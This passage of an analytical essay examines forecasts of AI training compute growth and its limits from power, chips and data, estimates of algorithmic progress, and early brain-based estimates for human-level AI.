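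The gap depends on the line's height as well as its slope. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero's level in October 2017, it would have reached about a million petaflop/s-days by May 2020, nearly 300 times GPT-3's total. Lohn and Musser's line must have run well below AlphaGo Zero, so the slowdown after AlphaGo Zero looked much smaller. They acknowledged that growth might have begun to slow. A trillion-parameter model would have needed an estimated 42,000 petaflop/s-days, and one released in October 2021 would have been a year behind the line.

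Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of following the compute trend using Google's rental rates, assuming that chips always ran at full speed. On that trend, the largest training run would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. The cost would pass that of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), in October 2022 and that of finding the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023. It would exceed the Apollo programme's peak share of GDP, worth about $450 billion a year today, in October 2024 and the entire GDP of the United States in June 2026.

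Cheaper computing hardly changed the result. The line would cross US GDP in November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

The supply of chips gave a similar date. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year. At that rate, by the end of 2025 a single model would need every such chip in every data centre for three years. That figure was far too high because they assumed that data centres took the same share of Nvidia's chips as of its revenue, although data-centre chips cost more than most. Their method implies 28 million Nvidia chips a year, whereas Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* later cited reported shipments of 2.64 million in 2022. But correcting a tenfold error brings the limit forward by only about a year, to around the end of 2024.

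CSET was right that the old growth rate couldn't last. June 2026 has passed, and nobody has spent close to the GDP of the United States on a training run. The report was wrong about what would replace that growth. Lohn and Musser expected progress to rely more on better algorithms and on tailoring models to particular uses. They advised governments to invest in talent instead of simply outspending rivals on compute. They also suggested that GPT-4 was late because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 into products such as the programming tool Codex.

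Fourteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which it had trained with about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. Frontier compute has kept growing since, even as algorithms have improved. Lohn and Musser had thought the difficulty of coordinating large numbers of chips might be the main obstacle to larger models, citing one that ran on 4,480 GPUs. According to Epoch AI, xAI later built a cluster of over 100,000 GPUs to train Grok 3.

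Lohn and Musser mistakenly treated the end of one growth rate as the end of growth driven by compute. Doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000 in five years, while today's rate of 5× a year multiplies it by 3,125. The faster rate was unaffordable, but that didn't show that the slower one was too. Lohn and Musser did write that growth would probably slow rather than stop abruptly, but their policy advice assumed a much bigger change than the one that followed.

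### What a training run in 2030 would need

Epoch's 2030 study, which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published in August 2024, applied the same kind of check to the slower trend. It asked whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year until 2030, when the largest run would reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4. These were its estimates of what each input would allow:

| Input | Supply in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
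|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delays | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, with power the most likely limit, followed by chips. That conclusion doesn't necessarily hold for the growth of 5× a year shown on Epoch's current dashboard. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, that rate would give about 3 × 10^30 FLOP by the end of 2030, which is above Epoch's entire range for the run size that power would allow.

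**Power.** The calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, for a total of 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. However, Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the work done per watt, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

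27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5.6 GW,

which Epoch rounded to 6 GW. A later white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute gives a range of 4–16 GW for the largest runs in 2030.

On the supply side, Epoch expected US data centre capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 30 GW of the 90 GW available for AI. It assumed that the leading company would have a third of that 30 GW and use 80% of its share for one training run. The run would therefore get 26% of the AI capacity, or 8 GW, which is just enough for the projected run.

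The 80% figure is doubtful. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* found that training, experiments and inference each take roughly a third of AI power. If a company gave only a third of its power to the run, the run would get about 3 GW, half of what it needs.

But AI power capacity has grown faster than the 2024 study assumed. OpenAI's rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Outside forecasts cited there predict that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, and OpenAI expects to have at least 10 GW in 2027. A single company could then have more power in 2027 than the 2024 study's central estimate of what would be available for one training run in 2030. To use it all for one run, the company would still need to link many sites, since the largest data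 centres are only now approaching 1 GW.

Getting permission and equipment for power plants is a bigger problem than paying for them. Epoch's 2030 study estimated that building and running gas plants for a cluster of H100s would add about 20% to the cost of the chips. This would rise to 40% by 2030 because chips would get cheaper faster than they became more energy-efficient. Developers can build gas or solar plants in under two years, but US transmission lines take about ten years, and new plants wait five years on average to connect to the grid.

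**Chips and memory.** A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one company can obtain at most a fifth of world supply, that supply must be about 100 million. The 2030 study identified two production bottlenecks: advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers had nearly sold out until 2026. It projected that annual AI chip production would grow by 30–100%.

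By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold a total of about 20 million H100 equivalents. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in 2027. Part of the growth comes from better chips, which reduces the packaging capacity needed. For example, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the computing power shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI. These comparisons use each chip's specified peak speed, and Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* warns that real performance can differ.

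Supply is still tight. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch estimated in May that demand for inference was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Lohn and Musser had warned that shortages could push up the price of computing. A forecast that assumes steadily falling prices would miss such an increase.

**Data.** The 2030 study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, over 30 times the largest training set known at the time. Developers usually increase a model's size in proportion to its data, so 30 times the data allows 30 × 30 = 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. This text alone would not be enough for the projected run, which would also need images and video or AI-generated text.

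Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that text will run out sooner, because mixture-of-experts models need more data than ordinary ones. For a model that uses only 1 in 32 of its parameters on each token, Nesov estimates 240 tokens per active parameter, compared with 20 in an older rule of thumb. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, a model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and one trained with 5 × 10^28 would need 1,400 trillion. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, but one commenter pointed out that the experiments behind this figure used less than a trillion tokens, so it may not hold for much larger datasets.

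**Communication delays.** A training run processes its data in batches, one after another, so the time each batch takes limits how large a run can be completed in a given period. Distance between data centres adds to that time, but not enough to be a serious obstacle. In the 2030 study's example, data centres all over the United States exchange updates through an 11,000 km loop of fibre, which takes 0.11 seconds per update. That allows 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

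### Build times and the length of training runs

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's computing capacity adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A developer can rent $30 million worth of GPUs almost at once and buy up to $1 billion worth in about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $300 billion investment would need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

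Investors who want to see returns before spending more will have to wait longer each time. OpenAI's computing hardware was worth about $15 billion in 2025, and its value was growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for the longer waits, Epoch expected one around 2035 instead. But it said the delay could be much shorter, since xAI had built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

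The slowdown hasn't appeared yet. By November 2026, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The 2025 analysis forecast Meta's Hyperion site, at over 1.5 GW, for late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's dashboard now lists a projected 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the site by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre. These results are evidence against long delays for data centres, but provide little evidence about new chip factories, which companies have less experience of building quickly.

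The lengthening of training runs, by about 1.4× a year, has been another source of growth, and it will probably end first. A developer that starts a long run commits itself to the methods and chips of that moment, while a rival that starts later can use better ones. In the simplest version of this trade-off, a run of T years that must finish by a fixed date is worth T × e^(−rT), where r is the combined rate of improvement. This is greatest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35×, so

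r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and T = 1 / 1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

If the current trend continues, runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If developers then stop extending them and change nothing else, growth of 5× a year falls to 5 / 1.4 = 3.6×. To keep growing at 5× a year, they would have to add chips faster.

### When one run would use the whole supply

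The quickest check on today's trend compares two of Epoch's growth rates. Training compute grows 5× a year, but the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5×. The largest run's share of supply therefore doubles every year. If its share is now s, the run will need the entire supply after

t = log(1 / s) / log(5 / 2.5) years.

If the share is 2% at the end of 2026, t is log 50 / log 2 = 5.6 years, so supply would run out in the middle of 2032. Starting from 1% would move that date a year later, and starting from 4% would move it a year earlier.

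| End of year | Share if supply grows 2.5× a year | Share if supply grows 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2% | 2% |
| 2027 | 4% | 3.3% |
| 2028 | 8% | 5.6% |
| 2029 | 16% | 9.3% |
| 2030 | 32% | 15% |
| 2031 | 64% | 26% |
| 2032 | 128% | 43% |

The right-hand column matters because a training run can use chips from earlier years as well as new ones. The installed stock is the sum of past sales, less retired chips. In 2025 it tripled to about 20 million H100 equivalents, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. The stock grew faster because it had started from almost nothing a few years earlier. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow to the same rate, so the true share should lie between the two columns.

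The stock also keeps growing after sales level off. If buyers add 33 million H100 equivalents in 2026, bringing the total to 53 million, and then add the same number every year, the stock would still grow by about 60% in 2027 and 40% in 2028. But some of the chips sold aren't running yet. If chips start running three months after they're sold, only about 16 million of the 20 million were operating at the end of 2025. With a six-month delay, the number falls to about 12 million.

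The assumed 2% may be too high. Sixteen million H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation would perform about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and Grok 4's training compute was 0.25% of that. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in 2034. If there are larger undisclosed runs, the date would be earlier.

No single run will get the whole supply, so growth must slow before a run's share reaches 100%. Epoch's 2030 study gives 26% as the share available to one run. A share of 2% in 2026 would reach that limit in the autumn of 2030. If a company can spare only a third of its capacity for the run, the limit is 11%, which the share would reach in the middle of 2029.

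Even the 2.5× growth in supply may be too expensive. Supply grows at roughly that rate if spending rises by 70% a year, as it has at the largest cloud companies, and each dollar buys 49% more computing power a year. According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That is almost 1% of world output and about 3% of US GDP, three times the share Carey thought the US government might devote to a single experiment. Another six years of 70% growth would bring it to $24 trillion a year, around a fifth of today's world output. The table's later rows therefore assume a chip supply that probably nobody could afford without much faster economic growth.

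Sales growth may already be slowing. Sales grew about 6× in 2023 and have grown 2.5× a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### Why some forecasters expect growth to continue

Those who expect growth to last until about 2030 point out that the leading developers still use only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of operating capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers had less than half. The leaders can therefore grow faster than the industry for a few years by outbidding other users. If two companies with a combined share of 20% quadrupled their compute every year while world capacity tripled, they would double their share in about two and a half years and hold around 80%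 after five.

A commenter on the 2019 post *On AI and Compute* argued that if buyers will pay for enormous numbers of chips, manufacturers will build more factories to meet the demand, and that costs may fall as they gain experience. The growth in chip sales since 2023 supports the first claim, but the rise in rental prices in 2026 shows that supply can still lag behind demand despite heavy investment.

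Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that existing trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can feasibly continue to 2030. It considers the most credible reasons for a departure from these trends to be a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research. The argument relies on AI earning enough to justify the spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but a few good quarters at one company can't show that the whole industry will recover a trillion dollars a year.

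Forecasters disagree less about what happens once developers can no longer increase their share of supply. Epoch estimates that growth of 4× a year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, which is possible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy. Nesov reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of individual training systems. He puts the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $22–28 billion in 2026, and if the trend continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI becomes far more capable by then.

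If budgets stop rising, compute per training system will grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4× a year. Nesov estimates that repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022–2028 would then take another 22 years. One commenter expected growth of 1.56× a year, because chip production would keep expanding and Nvidia would have to accept lower profits. At that rate, the same increase would take 17 years. Nesov replied that lower profits could reduce costs only once, by at most 60%, saving less than three years. Another commenter thought AI progress would not slow noticeably until two or three years after compute growth did, because developers would still be learning to use the hardware they had.

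## Turning compute into capability

Training a language model with more compute predictably improves its accuracy at guessing the next piece of text. A forecaster still has to link that accuracy to useful abilities and account for better training methods, which achieve more with the same compute.

### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

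loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) cites experiments that put β at around 0.37. At that value, ten times as much data divides the third term by 10^0.37, or 2.3, and halving the term takes 6.5 times as much data. Compute grows about fivefold in a year. If α is similar to β and a developer uses that increase to scale N and D by the same factor, both terms shrink by about a quarter.

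The formula covers one type of model, trained in one way on one kind of text. It predicts the loss of a larger model before anyone builds it, but not how well that model will write software or prove theorems. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a better mix of data and better tools around the model can all make it more capable without lowering its loss.

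Researchers can compare compute with test scores directly, without using the loss. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* for 809 language models and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that ten times the compute raises the log-odds of the score by 0.79, which lifts a score of 50% to 69% but a score of 90% only to 95%.

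Individual models vary widely around this average. Among models from the same major developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. At the average slope, a 41-fold difference in compute corresponds to the difference between scores of 50% and 78%. A forecaster who knows only a model's FLOP can therefore be far off about its score, even on an existing test.

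### Effective compute

To allow for better methods, forecasters use effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. Suppose this year's largest training run uses 5× as much compute as last year's, and that better methods have cut the compute needed for any given performance to a third. The new model should then perform like one trained with last year's methods on

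5 × 3 = 15 times as much compute.

After three years at these rates, effective compute would have grown 3,375-fold, the product of a 125-fold gain from physical compute and a 27-fold gain from algorithms. The term "algorithmic progress" is loose, since most estimates of it also include the gain from better training data.

The 3× comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They fitted the scaling law to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using loss on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. To represent progress, they replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow over time:

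N × e^(α′t) and D × e^(β′t),

where t is the number of years since a reference date. A model of fixed size then counts as larger the later it appears. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the combined rate α′ + β′. They found that it doubled every 8.4 months through better methods alone, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central value is 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×.

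Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that methods became 22,000 times as efficient. The dataset contains no example of even a 10,000-fold gain, because nobody trained the older kinds of model with close to modern amounts of compute.

### Faster estimates

A later study used test scores instead of loss. Most tests are useful for only a few years, because early models all fail them and later ones all pass. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one scale with the formula

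score = σ(s × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is now the difficulty of the test, s is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. Epoch AI uses this method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

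They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b.

Here k is the gain from more compute and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. This result depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4× a year, using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×.

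MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. For each level of capability, it finds each model that reached that level with less compute than any before it, and fits a line through those records. The median rate across levels from 2023 to 2025 was 16× a year. An average that weighted the levels by the author's judgement was about 60×.

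These trend lines are often based on only a few models, and extrapolating from a single pair can give absurd results. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or over 200 million, in a year.

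Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the capability level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute. A hard target might have taken those models an enormous amount of compute, so algorithms get nearly all the credit. The choice of models can affect the estimate even more. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among large developers, but nearly 8,000-fold once they included small ones.

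Falling prices are another measure of progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running a finished model to reach a given score fell 5–10× a year. The paper then counted only open models, whose prices include little profit because anyone can host them, and removed the effect of falling hardware costs, which left about 3× a year from better algorithms. This matches the 2024 estimate partly by coincidence, because the 2024 estimate was for training models rather than using them.

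Several of these estimates barely count the gains from reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. Redwood Research guessed in May 2025 that including them gives 4.5× a year. Epoch AI's essay guesses 10×, with an 80% interval of 2–50×. It was written by a researcher who helped produce the 3× estimate, and who says his new number could change from day to day.

Combining each rate with 5× growth in physical compute gives:

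| Source | Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute per year | Physical compute's share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 15× | 59% |
| Redwood Research | 4.5× | 23× | 52% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× (1–50×) | 30× (5–250×) | 47% (29–100%) |
| Epoch AI essay | 10× (2–50×) | 50× (10–250×) | 41% (29–70%) |
| MIRI, catch-up | 16–60× | 80–300× | 28–37% |

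The shares are in logarithms so that they add up. The last row is an extreme case rather than a forecast for the leading models, because catch-up progress includes tricks that help small models imitate large ones. These tricks may do little for a developer trying to build something better than any existing model. Even without that row, the central estimates range from 15× to 50× a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of 37 after three years.

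### Why the data can't separate compute from methods

Compute, methods and the calendar have all moved together, and this causes much of the disagreement. Suppose capability rises by k points for each tenfold increase in compute and by g points a year from better methods. If compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude every year without fail, capability rises by

0.7k + g

points a year. The data reveal only this sum. If capability rises by 14 points a year, then k = 10 and g = 7 fit perfectly, but so do k = 18 and g = 1.4. Collecting more models from the same trend doesn't help. To tell the two apart, researchers need models whose compute departs from the trend, or experiments that change one factor at a time.

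Ho and colleagues attempted the latter with the Llama comparison in their 2025 study. They found that the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale. With their average k, fivefold growth in compute contributes 0.27 units and better methods contribute 0.30. With the k from Llama 3.1, compute contributes 0.19 and methods 0.40. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

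Departures from the trend can also mislead, because developers don't choose their compute at random. Whitfill argues that they test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much to spend on a large run. If developers with the best methods also buy the most compute, a regression attributes to compute some gains that came from the methods, and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good methods instead let developers succeed with smaller runs, the regression overestimates it. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year could be estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on how the quality of methods was related to compute.

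Whitfill also found that the 2024 study put β at around 0.04, while controlled experiments put it at around 0.37. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so it could be about nine times too high. The compute needed for a given loss would then halve every six years instead of every eight months, and effective compute would grow by only 5.6× a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the experiments differ from the 2024 study in many other ways. The essay nevertheless calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of its author's own paper.

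Mertens and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by comparing models that came from the same period and developer but used very different amounts of compute. They found that shared algorithmic progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5× a year. They attributed 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute.

That last figure probably overstates compute's contribution. Their best model from the first period is Llama 2-70B, although GPT-4, released in the same period, used an estimated 25 times as much compute. They report that frontier compute rose nearly 5,000-fold by the time of GPT-4.5. Starting from Llama 2-70B, that would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, over 60 times Epoch's estimate from test scores and seven times the top of the range implied by its chips. Such an overestimate might also explain why GPT-4.5 looks unusually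 inefficient in their results.

### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

Multiplying 5 by 3 assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations each cut compute by less than a factor of two, and the saving hardly depended on scale.

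The exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer behind today's language models. At a fairly high loss, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times less. The researchers extended the two curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 and estimated these savings:

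| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The first two changes save more compute at larger scales, and together they account for 88% of the total savings on a log scale. For a model trained with only 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of progress might reduce the compute needed by a factor of just 20.

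The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. If developers train a modern transformer with more compute every year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything new. Its advantage over a slightly simpler transformer stays at 2×.

The same result links algorithmic progress to compute growth. The researchers assumed that compute grows 4.1× a year. If the advantage rises 63% a year, it is proportional to compute raised to the power log 1.63 / log 4.1, or 0.35. If compute grew only 1.4× a year, the advantage would rise by 12% a year.

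These numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale of the headline result. The researchers also ran no experiments on training data. Epoch's essay suggests that better data may explain most of the recent gains, because capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Companies now spend billions of dollars on data, much of it synthetic (written by other models).

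Neither explanation supports a fixed annual multiplier. Gains that depend on scale would slow if compute growth slowed, and gains from data depend on how much more good data developers can buy or generate.

### Extending capability trends directly

Forecasters can avoid these problems by ignoring the inputs and extending a trend in capability. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the most capable models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The rate for models without reasoning is 6 points a year. Epoch's trend for training compute shows no matching acceleration, although figures are missing for many reasoning models. A capability forecast based on compute alone would have missed the change.

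The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration but dated it to April 2024, before the first reasoning models. On their scale, progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The date and even the existence of the acceleration are uncertain, because their test also detected one in 38% of simulated datasets that had none. They also found that a forecaster who extended the earlier line in September 2024 would have made a slightly low forecast for the following year.

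Capability scores are hard to interpret, but the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, has a clearer meaning. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Ho and colleagues, METR found that the horizon had been doubling every 7 months, but possibly every 4 months from 2024. Over three years, a 7-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 35 and a 4-month one by 512, so the forecast depends more on which period's trend is used than on almost anything else. The measure also needs tasks that models can't yet do, so as horizons lengthen, testers have to find longer tasks and pay people to complete them for comparison.

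Time horizons and capability scores are strongly correlated. Ho and colleagues found that a linear fit between their score and the logarithm of the horizon explained 85% of the variation between models. Extending the trend in their score gives about 4.4 by October 2028, up from 2.65 for GPT-5. They converted the projected score into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The conversion is exponential, so an error of 0.1 in the score changes the horizon by 45%.

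A single score also hides differences between abilities. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the ECI with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. The software engineering score is more relevant to forecasting the automation of programming.

### GPT-5 and reasoning models

GPT-5 is the clearest case of capability rising without more training compute. OpenAI released it in August 2025, about half a year after GPT-4.5. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap equal to a year of progress at the frontier. At their average k, closing that gap through compute alone would have taken 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute.

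GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. A fifth of Grok 4's compute is about 10^26 FLOP, which is slightly below the range implied by GPT-4.5's chips but above Epoch's estimate from test scores, so we can't be certain which model used more. But under any plausible pair of estimates, GPT-5 used far less than 28 times GPT-4.5's compute.

Reinforcement learning explains part of the gain. Developers used it to teach models to reason. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. OpenAI then used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on its predecessor o1, according to Redwood Research. This was cheaper than scaling up the main training run because reinforcement learning had used little compute before.

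That advantage is temporary. Redwood guessed in May 2025 that o3's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as GPT-4's main training run, and that companies had room for perhaps 30 times more. Once they reach that limit, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as their total supply. A trend fitted to the earlier, faster growth would then overestimate later growth.

The extra computation that reasoning models use for each answer also matters, and a forecast based on training compute leaves it out. Gundlach and colleagues found that although the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell quickly, the cost of running whole benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer.

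Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, further weakens the link between compute and capability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, which is far less than it would have needed to reach the same result without the larger one.

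### What a compute slowdown would do

Suppose budgets stop rising and growth in physical compute falls to Nesov's 1.4× a year. The effect on capability depends on which account of algorithmic progress is right. These figures assume that ECI points keep rising in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute:

| Algorithmic progress | Effective compute before | Effective compute after | ECI points per year |
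|---|---|---|---|
| 10× a year, whatever happens to compute | 50× | 14× | 14 → 9 |
| 3× a year, whatever happens to compute | 15× | 4.2× | 14 → 7 |
| 3× a year, entirely dependent on scale | 15× | 1.8× | 14 → 3 |

In the last row, algorithmic gains shrink along with compute growth, to about 1.26× a year. This is more pessimistic than what Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found, since some of the innovations they tested helped equally at every scale. The first row is optimistic, because it assumes researchers can keep finding improvements without larger experiments. According to one of GPT-4.5's developers, many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, so a shortage of compute would make good ideas harder to identify.

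Published forecasts differ in the same way. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that with training compute held fixed, better methods would add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), a little over half the current rate. Mertens and colleagues expect that frontier progress may slow significantly, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress too.

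Redwood Research attributed most of the progress between 2023 and 2025 to algorithms, and judged that a new model trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods wouldn't be much worse than o3. It expected compute growth to slow by around 2029, and AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years later. With such a delay, capability trends could appear unchanged until the early 2030s even if compute growth had already slowed.

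## Turning compute into a date for human-level AI

Forecasters turn a compute trend into a date for human-level AI by choosing an amount of computing to represent human ability and estimating when the trend will reach it. Most base this amount on the human brain, the only system known to have that ability. Early forecasters compared the brain's speed with the speed of hardware that people could afford to run. Later forecasters compared the total computation a brain performs as it develops with the FLOP used in a training run, because fast hardware is of little use without a trained model.

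### Moravec, Kurzweil and the price of a brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's speed from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take

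100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for a whole brain.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. He rated Deep Blue's special chips at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the world champion, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so the near-equal strength of Kasparov and Deep Blue seemed to support the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if the estimate had been ten times higher, a three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

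The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure. He argued that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so humanlike robots would not arrive until a "brain" cost about $1,000. At the rate of progress then, that would happen in the 2020s. In 1988, he had expected strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second, his estimate for the brain at the time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), within two years of Moravec's forecast, but strong AI didn't follow.

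The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated in his book *The Singularity Is Near* that the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, calculated what it would cost to run hardware that met his estimate, Moravec's, and three by Sandberg and Bostrom for simulating a brain in increasing detail. She then calculated when each would cost $100 an hour, about as much as a skilled person, if prices fell tenfold every four years. The last column here uses the slower rate that AI Impacts measured two years later, tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

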